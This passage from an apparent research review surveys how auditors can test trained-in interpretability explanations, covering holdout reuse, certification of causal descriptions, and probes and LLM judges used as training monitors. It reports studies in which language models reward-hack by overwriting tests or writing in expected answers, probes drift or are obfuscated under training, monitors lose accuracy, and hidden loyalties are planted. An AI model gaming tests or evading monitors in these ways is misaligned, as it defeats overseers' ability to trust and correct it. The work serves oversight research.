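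Justifying any particular restriction is harder. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust linear maps but say they can't support this intuition with a formal argument. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. There is also strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. A linear map could miss these concepts, but a more complex map may create the structure it is meant to detect, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

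Trained-in explanations largely avoid this dilemma if the developer fixes a simple map in advance. In the digit-pointer network, the map assigns each of four digits its own quadrant of the activations, which can be done in only 24 ways. A map this simple can't apply the pointer rule, so if the swaps succeed, the network must be applying it, at least on the pairs tested. Developers can also train a network to store its variables in a simple form, whereas someone studying a finished network has to guess the form. The dilemma would return if developers trained a complex map along with the network, so an auditor needs to know which map produced the score.

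A simple map is less useful for finding what the description leaves out. Training pushes the network to store the four digits where the map places them, but doesn't push it to store anything else in an equally simple form. For example, the network could learn to answer 0 when it detects a smudge, and store that rule in a form the map doesn't cover.

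## Can held-out interventions restore independence?

An auditor who distrusts a trained conformity score can run interventions that the developers never trained on. Repeating the developers' intervention on new inputs shows whether the network learned only the pairs it was trained on. The auditor needs a different kind of intervention, such as drawing marks in the margin, to find a side route like the smudge habit.

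### How reuse wears out a held-out set

Held-out inputs stop providing an independent test if developers keep consulting them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Following a common procedure, they kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets. They had used the held-out set to choose the attributes, so it could no longer reveal the overfitting.

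Developers do something similar when they use held-out interchange accuracy to choose an alignment, set a loss weight, or decide when to stop training, as Gupta and colleagues did with their InterpBench networks.

Dwork and colleagues' solution is to let developers consult the held-out data only through an algorithm, which they call Thresholdout. For a conformity score it would work like this:

1. The developer submits a network, and the algorithm computes its average score on the training interventions and on the held-out ones.
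2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, the algorithm returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the developer can't work out exactly where it lies.
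4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

This prevented the overfitting on the random data. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of times it can report overfitting grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes an alternative that returns only yes or no and can test a much wider class of hypotheses.

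Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, give a general limit on how far reuse can inflate a score. For scores between 0 and 1,

expected inflation ≤ √( I ÷ 2n )

Here n is the number of held-out interventions, and I is the mutual information (using natural logarithms) between those interventions and the developer's final network. If the developer never consults the held-out set, I is zero and there is no expected inflation. If the developer uses the set to choose among k finished networks, I is at most ln k.

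Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints (copies of a network from different points in training) and picks the one with the highest accuracy on 500 held-out interventions. The limit is √(4.6 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.07, so its score could be up to 7 percentage points too high on average. The actual inflation will often be smaller. For example, if every checkpoint had a true accuracy of 95% and their errors were independent, the best would typically score about 97%. Using 5,000 interventions would lower the limit to about 2 points.

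The same formula shows why giving developers less information helps. Suppose a developer can submit 100 networks, learns only whether each one passes or fails, and can revise each network in light of the earlier answers. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, so I could be as high as 69 and the limit is 26 points. If the auditor closes the test after the first failure, only 101 sequences are possible and the limit falls back to 7 points. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of reasoning in a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which restricts how many failures a developer can see.

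The limit is no help when developers train on the interventions themselves. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that I is infinite if the data and the model are both continuous and the data fully determine the model. In any case, these methods only keep the held-out average close to the average on further interventions of the same kind, so they don't help expose side routes.

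### Testing that adapts to earlier results

Audits also need protection from the auditor's own choices. Auditors may watch results as they arrive, run more tests of the kind that just failed, and stop once they feel convinced. An ordinary confidence interval assumes a fixed number of tests, so it can miss the true value more often than its stated error rate if the auditor keeps checking it and uses the results to decide when to stop.

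Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a method that stays valid under this kind of testing. The auditor first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and the quantity to estimate is the average score over both. The method then gives a range for that average that is valid at every sample size at once, so the auditor can look after each intervention and stop at any time. In the simplest version, the range after n interventions is

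observed average ± √( ln(2 ÷ δₙ) ÷ 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

The overall chance of error is δ, and δₙ is the part allotted to sample size n. These parts add up to δ. After 1,000 interventions with δ at 5%, the range is about ±9.5 percentage points, compared with ±4.3 for an auditor who committed to 1,000 in advance and looked at the results only once. A more complicated version gives much narrower ranges when the scores vary little.

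The method also lets auditors concentrate on suspected weaknesses. Suppose the declared distribution swaps each of the four digits a quarter of the time, and pointer swaps begin to fail. The auditor could use the declared distribution for 70% of the tests and swap only the pointer in the other 30%. Pointer swaps would then make up 47.5% of tests instead of 25%, so each pointer result gets a weight of 25 ÷ 47.5, or 0.53, and each result from another digit gets a weight of 1.43. If pointer swaps fail 20% of the time and the others never fail, the weighted average gives the true failure rate of 5%, whereas a simple average would give 9.5%.

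These guarantees hold only if scores lie in a fixed range, inputs are independent random draws, the network stays the same throughout, and the auditor decides how to sample the next intervention before seeing its result. They also cover only one claim chosen in advance, so an auditor who tests 20 explanations and reports the best one needs a further correction.

The choice of distribution of interventions can matter far more than sampling error. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and tested simplified versions of it as explanations. One version kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, this version agreed with the full network 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to establish at least 90% agreement. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%. A developer could report either figure for the same explanation, and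 both would be statistically sound.

In these experiments, concentrating on failures took more tests than random sampling. To show that one poor explanation fell below 70% agreement, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests, and a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 118. To show that a borderline explanation reached 90%, the figures were 1,217 and 3,800. Asiaee also says that the method estimates a score reliably but can't establish that the score measures the right thing. The method therefore can't turn a trained score into an independent one.

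### What new kinds of intervention can reveal

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an auditor can miss by testing only familiar inputs. It uses a coloured version of the digit-pointer task, in which each image contains a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits from 5 up count as large. A large pointer selects the digit on the right, and any other pointer selects the one on the left. The task is to say whether the selected digit is large. Each digit also has a hue between green and red. In the ordinary images, large digits are always close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can answer correctly every time using either shape or hue.

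Khanzadeh and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on up to 60,000 of these images. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either changing its hue or replacing it with a digit of the other size. The networks' answers disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of edits. A rule based only on hue disagrees with those labels equally often, and the researchers conclude that the networks had learned to use hue.

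More data of the same kind barely reduced disagreement, which was 27% after training on 100 images and 26% after 60,000. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random hue, training on 60,000 images reduced disagreement to 3%. They also prove that no method can distinguish shape from hue using ordinary images alone, however many there are, because those images never include the combinations needed to tell them apart.

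Some of their networks had a trained-in explanation. In these, a separate encoder reduces each digit to the value of a single unit, and a router passes on the value for the selected digit. Training rewarded each unit for matching its digit's size, but hue and size were perfectly matched in the training images, so a unit that tracked hue would be rewarded equally. The networks scored 100% on held-out images, but predictions based on the intended description, in which the units represent size, were off by more than 0.05 in output probability for 32% of interventions. Each intervention had a total size of at most 1, counting a digit replacement as 1 and a hue change as the amount of the change.

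Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure called Interventional Separation Selection for finding out what such a network does. The auditor begins with all the candidate descriptions that fit 3,000 ordinary images. Each candidate specifies how the three units respond to every combination of size and hue. The auditor looks for interventions on which two candidates predict clearly different outputs, runs the one that takes the least effort, and discards the candidates that were wrong. The auditor repeats this until no intervention within a set limit on effort would make the remaining candidates' predictions differ by more than 0.05.

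If the true description was among the candidates at the start, all the surviving candidates now predict the network's output to within 0.05 on every permitted intervention, including those nobody has run. The auditor can certify this. With a cost limit of 0.5, certification took an average of 13.6 interventions per image, out of about 210 possible. Choosing interventions at random, with the same stopping rule, cost more than eight times as much.

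Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the certificates by running every permitted intervention. The true description was among the candidates for 96% of images, and all 1,728 certificates for those images were correct. For the other images, 12% of certificates were void, meaning at least one surviving description was wrong about a permitted intervention. Each certificate covers only edits to a single image, so an auditor can't extend it to the whole task.

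The results are useful to an auditor because they describe the network rather than its training target. In a simpler version of the study, with only pure red and pure green digits, the researchers trained 20 networks to match randomly chosen descriptions. The certificates recovered the chosen description for 98% of images. For the other images, the network had departed from its training target on some handwritten digits, and the certificate described what the network did instead.

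### When every candidate shares the same mistake

The procedure can fail without warning if no candidate is true. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks in which the pointer's unit had no effect on the output. The router got its information about the pointer from a second encoder instead. The unit and the second encoder agreed on all ordinary images, so the candidates fitted the data perfectly.

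When the auditor could edit only the image, the certificates for these networks were correct, because the candidates could still predict how the output would respond to changes in hue. But when the auditor could also set the pointer's unit directly, 97% of runs with a cost limit of 1 ended in a void certificate. Every candidate implied that setting the unit could change which digit the network selected, but it had no effect. The procedure runs only interventions on which candidates disagree, so it does not test predictions they all share.

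The researchers then tried up to 20 random interventions that the procedure had not used, and these exposed 69% of the void certificates. In the red-and-green version, with a cost limit of 2, every certificate for such networks was void when the auditor could alter the units, and 20 random interventions exposed 93% of them.

The red-and-green version also shows that a trained score can mislead. The researchers had trained the pointer's unit to report the pointer's size, and it was right for 99% of digits whose colour didn't match their size. An auditor who measured only concept accuracy would conclude that the explanation had passed a demanding new test, even though the network didn't use the size information that the unit represented.

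### How many random checks are enough?

If a network deviates from its explanation on a share ρ of the interventions that an auditor might draw, the chance that m independent random checks all miss the deviation is

P(missed) = (1 − ρ)ᵐ

To keep this chance below β, the auditor needs about ln(1/β) ÷ ρ checks, the formula that Khanzadeh and colleagues give. For a 95% chance of finding the deviation, that comes to about 3 ÷ ρ:

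| Share of interventions affected | Chance that 20 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | about 30 |
| 5% | 36% | about 60 |
| 1% | 82% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 98% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | about 30,000 |

The 69% detection rate is what we would expect if each void certificate were wrong on roughly 6% of interventions, although the true share probably varied between certificates. Side routes that matter for safety could be much rarer than that.

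Suppose an auditor thinks a network has a 70% chance of being faithful and that the only alternative is a side route affecting 1% of interventions. A faithful network always passes, while a network with the side route has an 82% chance of passing 20 checks. Passing 20 checks therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.2, and raises the probability that the network is faithful from 70% to 74%. Passing 300 checks has a ratio of about 20 and raises it from 70% to 98%.

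All this depends on the distribution from which the auditor draws interventions. If they never include a smudge, no number of checks will find the smudge habit. An auditor who adds random marks to the margin has some chance of finding it, but will need about 3 million checks if the network responds to only one mark in a million.

A specific suspicion can therefore save the auditor many checks. If it lets the auditor choose interventions in which the deviation affects 10% of cases instead of 1%, about 30 checks are enough instead of 300. A single clear failure disproves the claim that nothing else affects the output, so the auditor needs Asiaee's weights only to estimate how common the deviation is. Random checks are still useful alongside targeted ones because they can expose a mistake that nobody suspected. In the side-route networks, random probing ruled out every candidate in 97% of runs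 with a cost limit of 1, whereas the more efficient procedure issued void certificates.

### Can unnatural internal states mislead an auditor?

New kinds of internal intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its behavior in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can make a false explanation look true. They study interventions that change activations only along a chosen direction, which may combine many neurons.

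A very small network shows the problem. It has one input, x, and three hidden units:

h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network copies its input to its output entirely through h₃. The first unit varies without affecting the output, and the second never varies, though it would strongly affect the output if it did.

A base input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose an investigator believes that the network stores x along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Swapping along that direction replaces the base's value of h₁ + h₂, which is 1, with the source's value, which is 5, by adding 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the investigator's explanation predicts. But neither h₁ nor h₂ affects the output in normal use. The swap changed h₂ based on the information in h₁, which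 activated a dormant pathway.

In this example, the investigator can expose the mistake by repeating the swap while holding h₂ at its usual value of 0. The output then stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues report similar cases in GPT-2 small. The model was given unfinished sentences in which one of two people gives something away, and had to name the other person. They found a direction in one layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier research had concluded that this layer contributes very little to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that does appear to carry this information, and supported that finding with separate experiments on how the model uses it. They don't reject such interventions altogether, but advise looking for this kind of additional evidence before trusting a successful swap.

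In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such directions illusions, because they consider the directions real facts about how networks represent information. They also object to Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that can't affect the next layer, repeats the swap with what remains, and treats a much weaker effect as a sign of an illusion. Both sides accept h₃ as the right answer in the small network, but when Wu and colleagues apply the test to h₃, the output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject it.

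This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because it depends on whether a direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Wu and colleagues use the shorter direction that remains, but they note that the original code rescales it to full length, and say that this would make the apparent illusion even larger. In this network, rescaling instead restores the output to 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, so the rescaled test doesn't distinguish them, and the test is a poor guide here with or without rescaling.

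Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. Interchange accuracy for the disputed directions was between 0% and 4.2%, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and that preference can shrink a lot without changing the answer. An auditor who relied on interchange accuracy would have rejected these directions. The small network proves that a dormant pathway can produce a perfect score, but the GPT-2 evidence doesn't show that this happens in real language models.

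Training with the interchange loss could make a dormant pathway more likely. Makelov and colleagues studied finished networks, where such a pathway could only exist by accident. The interchange loss rewards a network for giving the right answer after a swap, even if the pathway that produces the answer does nothing on ordinary inputs. A network could therefore learn to use one pathway for ordinary inputs and another for swapped states. Testing new pairs of inputs wouldn't reveal this, because the second pathway would work for them too.

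The size of the risk depends on where the swap takes place. In Geiger and colleagues' digit-pointer network, the swaps happen very early, where each quadrant of the activations depends almost entirely on its own corner of the image. Replacing the quadrant for a 5 with the quadrant for a 9 produces nearly the same state as a real grid with a 9 in that corner, so there is little reason to distrust the result. This similarity also means that editing the digit in the image would be almost the same test as the trained swap and would add little new evidence. Swaps in later layers could add more, but they may produce unnatural states.

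Edits to the image avoid that problem, since the network computes all its own activations, but they can't show which internal parts produced the answer. In the side-route networks, image edits led to certificates that were right about behaviour, but only altering the pointer's unit could show that the network didn't use it. An auditor who mainly wants to know how a network will behave can rely on image edits, but confirming the steps in the explanation requires intervening inside the network. The auditor should then check that a successful swap works through pathways that are also active on ordinary inputs.

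## Can a fresh interpretability tool restore independence?

An auditor can also keep the network and the inputs the same and change the tool. A fresh tool is an interpretability method, or a newly fitted copy of one, that played no part in training the network. For example, if a developer trained a network until its input gradients were blank over part of an image, the auditor can check that part with a method that doesn't use gradients. How much evidence a fresh tool adds depends on how often it and the original tool go wrong on the same networks. Several research groups have measured this.

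### Training on one attribution method and grading with others

The simplest test uses the images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner that Ross and colleagues used to teach networks to ignore a shortcut. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, trained networks on these images in several ways and examined each one with three attribution tools: input gradients, GradCAM and LIME. GradCAM makes a coarser map from gradients at a late layer. LIME hides parts of the image in many combinations and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, so it needs no gradients.

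For each map they calculated a wrong-reason score, the percentage of the square's area that the map highlights. In a follow-up, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, added Integrated Gradients, which averages input gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The scores are averages over five training runs, and the test images have squares of random shades:

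| What the training changed | Input gradients | Integrated Gradients | GradCAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 78.9% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8% |
| Penalty on GradCAM | 11.9 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 97.4% |
| Penalty on influence functions, which trace a prediction to training examples | 2.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 99.1% |
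| Corrected images added, no penalty on explanations | 7.3 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 98.9% |

When training penalized input gradients or GradCAM explanations, the penalized tool's score fell almost to zero. Most of the other tools' scores fell by only about half or two thirds. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the explanation method used in training, but note that the benefit extends beyond that method.

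The last row helps separate changes in the network's behaviour from changes in its maps. These networks were trained without any explanation in the loss, yet they resisted the squares as well as the networks trained with a penalty on input gradients. The two sets also look similar under GradCAM and LIME. They differ most under input gradients, which the developers had optimised in one set, and under Integrated Gradients, which are built from input gradients. An auditor who chose Integrated Gradients as a second opinion would therefore learn very little from seeing another perfect score.

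The high LIME scores are harder to interpret. They might mean that the networks still respond to the squares, but networks trained on digits without squares reached 98.8% accuracy, so the squares can hardly have been causing mistakes. LIME may highlight some of the corner whatever the network does. To find out, an auditor would need LIME's score for a network that never had a square to learn from, because a fresh tool needs a baseline just as the trained score does.

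Training on more tools makes the maps look even better. When the 2023 follow-up penalised input gradients, GradCAM and influence functions together, the scores were 0.0 for input gradients, 0.0 for Integrated Gradients and 3.5 for GradCAM. LIME, which was not used in training, still scored 27.9. The researchers recommend combining tools because no single one is best, which is sensible for improving a network but leaves an auditor with fewer fresh tools.

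Results on real photographs were less clear. Friedrich and colleagues also used pictures of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches. Penalising GradCAM explanations cut the GradCAM score from 35.2 to 0.9 and the LIME score from 63.6 to 34.7. Penalising input gradients halved the input-gradient score but cut the LIME score only to 58.9. Neither penalty improved accuracy. The researchers take the lower scores as proof that the methods work. The fall in the LIME score is better evidence of this, because training didn't optimise that score, and it supports the GradCAM penalty much more than the input-gradient penalty.

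They also trained networks with arbitrary masks instead of correct ones, a control that auditors could copy. With the penalty on input gradients, arbitrary masks raised accuracy on the digits by only 3.3 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for correct masks. With a penalty on a different attribution method, contextual decomposition, arbitrary masks raised it by 17.8 points and correct masks by 18.2. The content of the explanation made almost no difference in the second case, so the accuracy gain was not evidence that the network had adopted the explanation.

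### When the map improves more than the network

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) repeated the cross-method test with more kinds of shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a cue that matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of training images. The cue was a coloured square, the subject of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole picture. They trained some networks with a loss that pushed their input gradients onto the clothing, and others on extra copies of the images with the background removed.

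The loss on gradients increased the share of the attribution map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the cue was random by at most 1.6 points. Removing the background raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. When the researchers tested the networks with six attribution methods, the improvements in the maps carried over well to two methods closely related to input gradients, but were weaker and less consistent under LIME and two other methods that don't rely on input gradients.

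Another of their checks hides the parts of an image that a map ranks as important and measures how much the network's output changes. This tests whether the map describes the network, without using the developer's mask. In the networks that had learned to rely on a coloured square, maps that correctly highlighted the square could do very well on this check. After one combination of training methods, accuracy improved and the maps moved onto the clothing, but they did worse on the check under every attribution method. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had moved the maps further towards the clothing than it had moved the network.

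The mask can't reveal such a gap, because it only shows whether a map agrees with the developer's description. An auditor should therefore also compare the map with the network's own responses. However, the researchers are not sure that testing those responses by hiding parts of an image captures the right notion of faithfulness for networks trained this way.

### Direct and indirect pressure on a probe

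For language models, the tool is more often a probe. For example, developers can train a probe to detect dishonest answers, then penalise the model when the probe gives an answer a high score. How they use the score in training affects whether the probe remains useful afterwards.

Suppose the model gives answer y with probability π(y), and the probe gives that answer a score s(y), which it computes from the model's activations. The expected penalty is

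Σ π(y) · s(y)

By the product rule, a change in the model's weights can alter the penalty in two ways:

gradient of penalty = Σ s(y) · ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇s(y)

The sum containing ∇π(y) changes how often the model gives each answer. The sum containing ∇s(y) changes the activations behind an answer, and therefore its score, even if the wording stays the same. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to compare training methods.

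Optimisation pressure is direct if it includes the ∇s(y) sum, which carries gradients through the probe into the model, and indirect if it omits that sum. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, exert only indirect pressure because they treat the reward as a plain number. They sample answers, compute a reward for each, and make the better answers more likely. The probe can lower an answer's reward, but no gradient passes through it. Taufeeque and colleagues prove this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a study of language models trained against deception probes.

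Suppose a model gives an honest answer, which scores 0.1, 60% of the time and a dishonest answer, which scores 0.9, 40% of the time. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. The penalty drops to 0.18 if the model gives the dishonest answer only 10% of the time. It also drops to 0.18 if the model still gives the dishonest answer 40% of the time but that answer's score falls to 0.3. Direct pressure rewards both changes equally, but indirect pressure rewards only the first, because only the first changes what the model writes.

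Indirect pressure can still make the score misleading. The model may learn to write answers that the probe rates highly but that are no more honest. Its activations can also change as a side effect, because every update alters the weights that produce them. Fel and colleagues stress that blocking the gradient doesn't prevent this change.

### Drift in probes that nobody trained against

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four models against a probe, using programming tasks on which the models could cheat. They found that training produced honest models in all four cases when the penalties from the probe and for departing from the original model's behaviour were both large enough. The honest models passed as many tests as models that had no incentive to cheat.

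A probe could also fail without any such training. In one experiment, a model had to write a Python function and could see the test that would grade it. A penalty on length rewarded the model for writing in the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The researchers measured their probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen dishonest answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC of their general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A fresh probe, fitted to examples of this kind of cheating, reached 1.00.

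This fall came from training that included no probe penalty, and adding one did not make the change larger. Taufeeque and colleagues call the change representation drift. They also found that the share of the model's responses endorsing writing in the answer rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. The model's activations may no longer have represented this behaviour as deception, although they still distinguished it from honest work.

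Ordinary training can make a probe unreliable even if the developers never used it in training. So an auditor needs to do more than confirm that the probe wasn't used, and can't infer from an unreliable probe that the developers trained against it.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, conclude instead that putting a probe's penalty in the reward is enough to teach a model to shift its activations, even though no gradient passes through the probe. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. To measure this shift, they ran the same text through the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. With an ordinary probe penalty, the score fell by an average of 0.24.

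Part of their evidence is that drift was larger when the probe's penalty made up more of the reward, but the correlation was weak (magnitude 0.24). The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the disagreement is unresolved. Leaving flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them eliminated the drift, but some models still learned to cheat.

Wong and colleagues also fitted a probe to the cheating from three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model never started cheating and the probe's scores didn't drift. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe again largely suppressed cheating, but its scores drifted by 0.32. A model's good behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe used in training still works.

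### Scoring on a frozen copy

Developers can protect the reward from drift by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the text that the model in training writes, and the probe reads the copy's activations. In the formula above, ∇s(y) is then zero, so only a change in the text can change the score.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact. Two probes found suspicious claims in text written by Google's Gemma-3-12B model. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each claim, and two other probes, running on the frozen copy, rewarded good retractions and corrections.

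The trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original, but only with the probes still attached. A change in how the trained model wrote unaided accounted for 10 of the 58 percentage points. Inserting corrections as the model wrote accounted for another 35 by making the rest of the text more accurate, and the corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13. The original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes as a monitor rather than from training on them.

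The reward probes also still worked after training. The researchers used them to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, running them first on the original model's activations and then on the trained model's, and the success rates were essentially the same. This result comes from one training run, but it is encouraging because these same probes supplied the training reward. Prasad and colleagues think the desired behaviour was easier to learn than a way to fool the probes, and they acknowledge that further training might change this.

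A frozen copy doesn't make the evaluation independent, though, because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both labelled the examples used to fit the probes and graded the final results. The researchers say that their evaluation reused the prompts and tools from data collection, so most labels agree with one another by construction. If Gemini tended to accept invented dates, for example, the probes would learn to accept them, training could make them more common, and the final grading would miss them. The researchers checked many labels by hand, which is more independent evidence than having Gemini grade them again.

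### Refitting a probe after training

An auditor can fit a new probe to activations from the finished model, whatever has happened to the original probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this with a small language model that replied to abusive comments. They had trained the model with probes in two ways. In the indirect method, they used a probe to select the least toxic of several replies and trained the model to prefer it. In the direct method, they added the probe's score to the loss and passed gradients through the probe.

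After training under direct pressure, the training probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without a probe. Refitted probes reached 0.973. However, the model's behaviour had barely changed. It gave toxic replies to 35 of the 100 test prompts when trained with the probe and to 38 when trained without it.

Indirect pressure worked better, cutting toxic replies from 23% to 14%. The training probe kept an AUC of 0.977, and refitted probes reached 0.926. Surprisingly, refitted probes reached only 0.770 when a separate program that reads only the text had chosen the replies. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy, so the exact ranking may not hold up. The results still suggest that keeping probes out of training does not guarantee that they will work better later.

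More recent work has tested larger models under stronger training pressure. The most demanding example is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which used probe scores as the only signal for making models safer and passed gradients through the probes. It reports that training against fixed probes improved the probes' scores but left the models' answers about as harmful as before. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. Afterwards, a new linear probe could detect harmfulness about as well as a probe on the original model.

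This is stronger evidence than survival after training against one fixed probe. When the probe is constantly updated, training pushes against whichever version currently works, so a newly fitted linear probe is close to those the model was trained against. But it is still the same kind of tool, so an auditor would learn more by adding a different kind.

Fel and colleagues, who like Prasad and colleagues work at the interpretability company Goodfire, found the same pattern when they trained models not to cheat. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe became much worse at detecting cheating, even when training had suppressed the cheating itself, but a refitted linear probe could detect it again. When no gradient passed through the score, the original probe stayed largely reliable. In another comparison, on harmful answers, scoring on a frozen copy reduced harm more than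 constantly updated probes did at the same level of general ability, and it kept the trained model easier to monitor.

| Study | Role of the probe in training | AUC of the original probe afterwards | AUC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues | None | 0.38–0.66 | 1.00 |
| Wehner and Fritz | Chose the preferred replies | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Wehner and Fritz | Gradients passed through it | 0.942 | 0.973 |

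The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models and behaviours differ. But refitting clearly helped where the original probe had badly deteriorated, as it had in the studies by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues. If an old probe fails and a new one of the same design succeeds, the information is still in the activations and has only changed form.

### What a refitted probe can tell an auditor

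To refit a probe, an auditor needs labelled examples of the behaviour. The perfect probe in *The Obfuscation Atlas* was fitted to examples of the exact kind of cheating it was meant to detect. An auditor searching for an unknown habit, such as the secret loyalties planted in *AuditBench*, has no examples to label. Successful training also makes examples scarcer. If 11% of replies are toxic, a sample of 500 contains only about 55 toxic ones.

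The value of a refitted probe also depends on the content of the trained-in explanation, since a model may represent something that it doesn't use. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. Suppose a developer has trained such a model to match the description "gender doesn't affect the score". If a fresh probe can read gender from the activations, that isn't evidence against the description, because the probe would probably succeed whether or not the description was true. If the description were "this layer contains no information about gender", the same result would disprove it.

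A fresh probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence. In an experiment on photographs of birds, Fel and colleagues found that two methods of removing a concept could leave information that a linear probe missed but a more flexible one recovered. They propose testing with the original probe, then refitted linear probes, then non-linear ones. An auditor who stops at the linear probe can say only that the concept is not linearly readable in that layer.

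### Monitors with the same blind spots

A fresh tool is most useful if its errors are unrelated to those of the tool used in training. Wong and colleagues tested how much this matters by building artificial monitors. They knew which answers involved cheating, so they flipped some of the correct labels at random to create monitors that were 90% or 70% accurate. They compared these with real monitors, which were either probes or large language models that judged the answers.

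The artificial monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as the real ones, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. To see how, suppose a real monitor catches 90% of cheating answers and always misses one kind, which makes up the other 10%. If training eliminates the kinds it catches, the monitor will catch none of the cheating that remains. An artificial monitor that misses 10% at random will still catch 90%.

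Random errors don't remove the incentive to cheat by themselves. Cheating earned 3.5 points before any penalty, and an honest attempt earned 0.5 points plus another 3 if it succeeded, which happened about 35% of the time. With a penalty of 3 points and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected rewards are:

Cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

Honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

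With a monitor that is right 70% of the time, the figures are 1.4 and 0.65, so cheating gets the higher reward. Accuracy therefore matters, and the artificial monitor with 90% accuracy did better than the one with 70%. But accuracy before training poorly predicted how well the real monitors would perform. Four language models judged about equally well at the start, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training.

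Nobody can build the artificial monitors for a real audit, because building them requires knowing the right answers in advance. In practice, independence depends on how far the errors of real tools overlap, and the results are discouraging. In three runs with one language model as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three judges that came from other developers and had played no part in the training. Those judges' accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%.

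The fresh judges therefore suffered at least two thirds of the damage, although the estimates are imprecise. The true fall for the last judge could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 48%. The researchers suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might have produced better results. Still, agreement among all three would give an auditor much less evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

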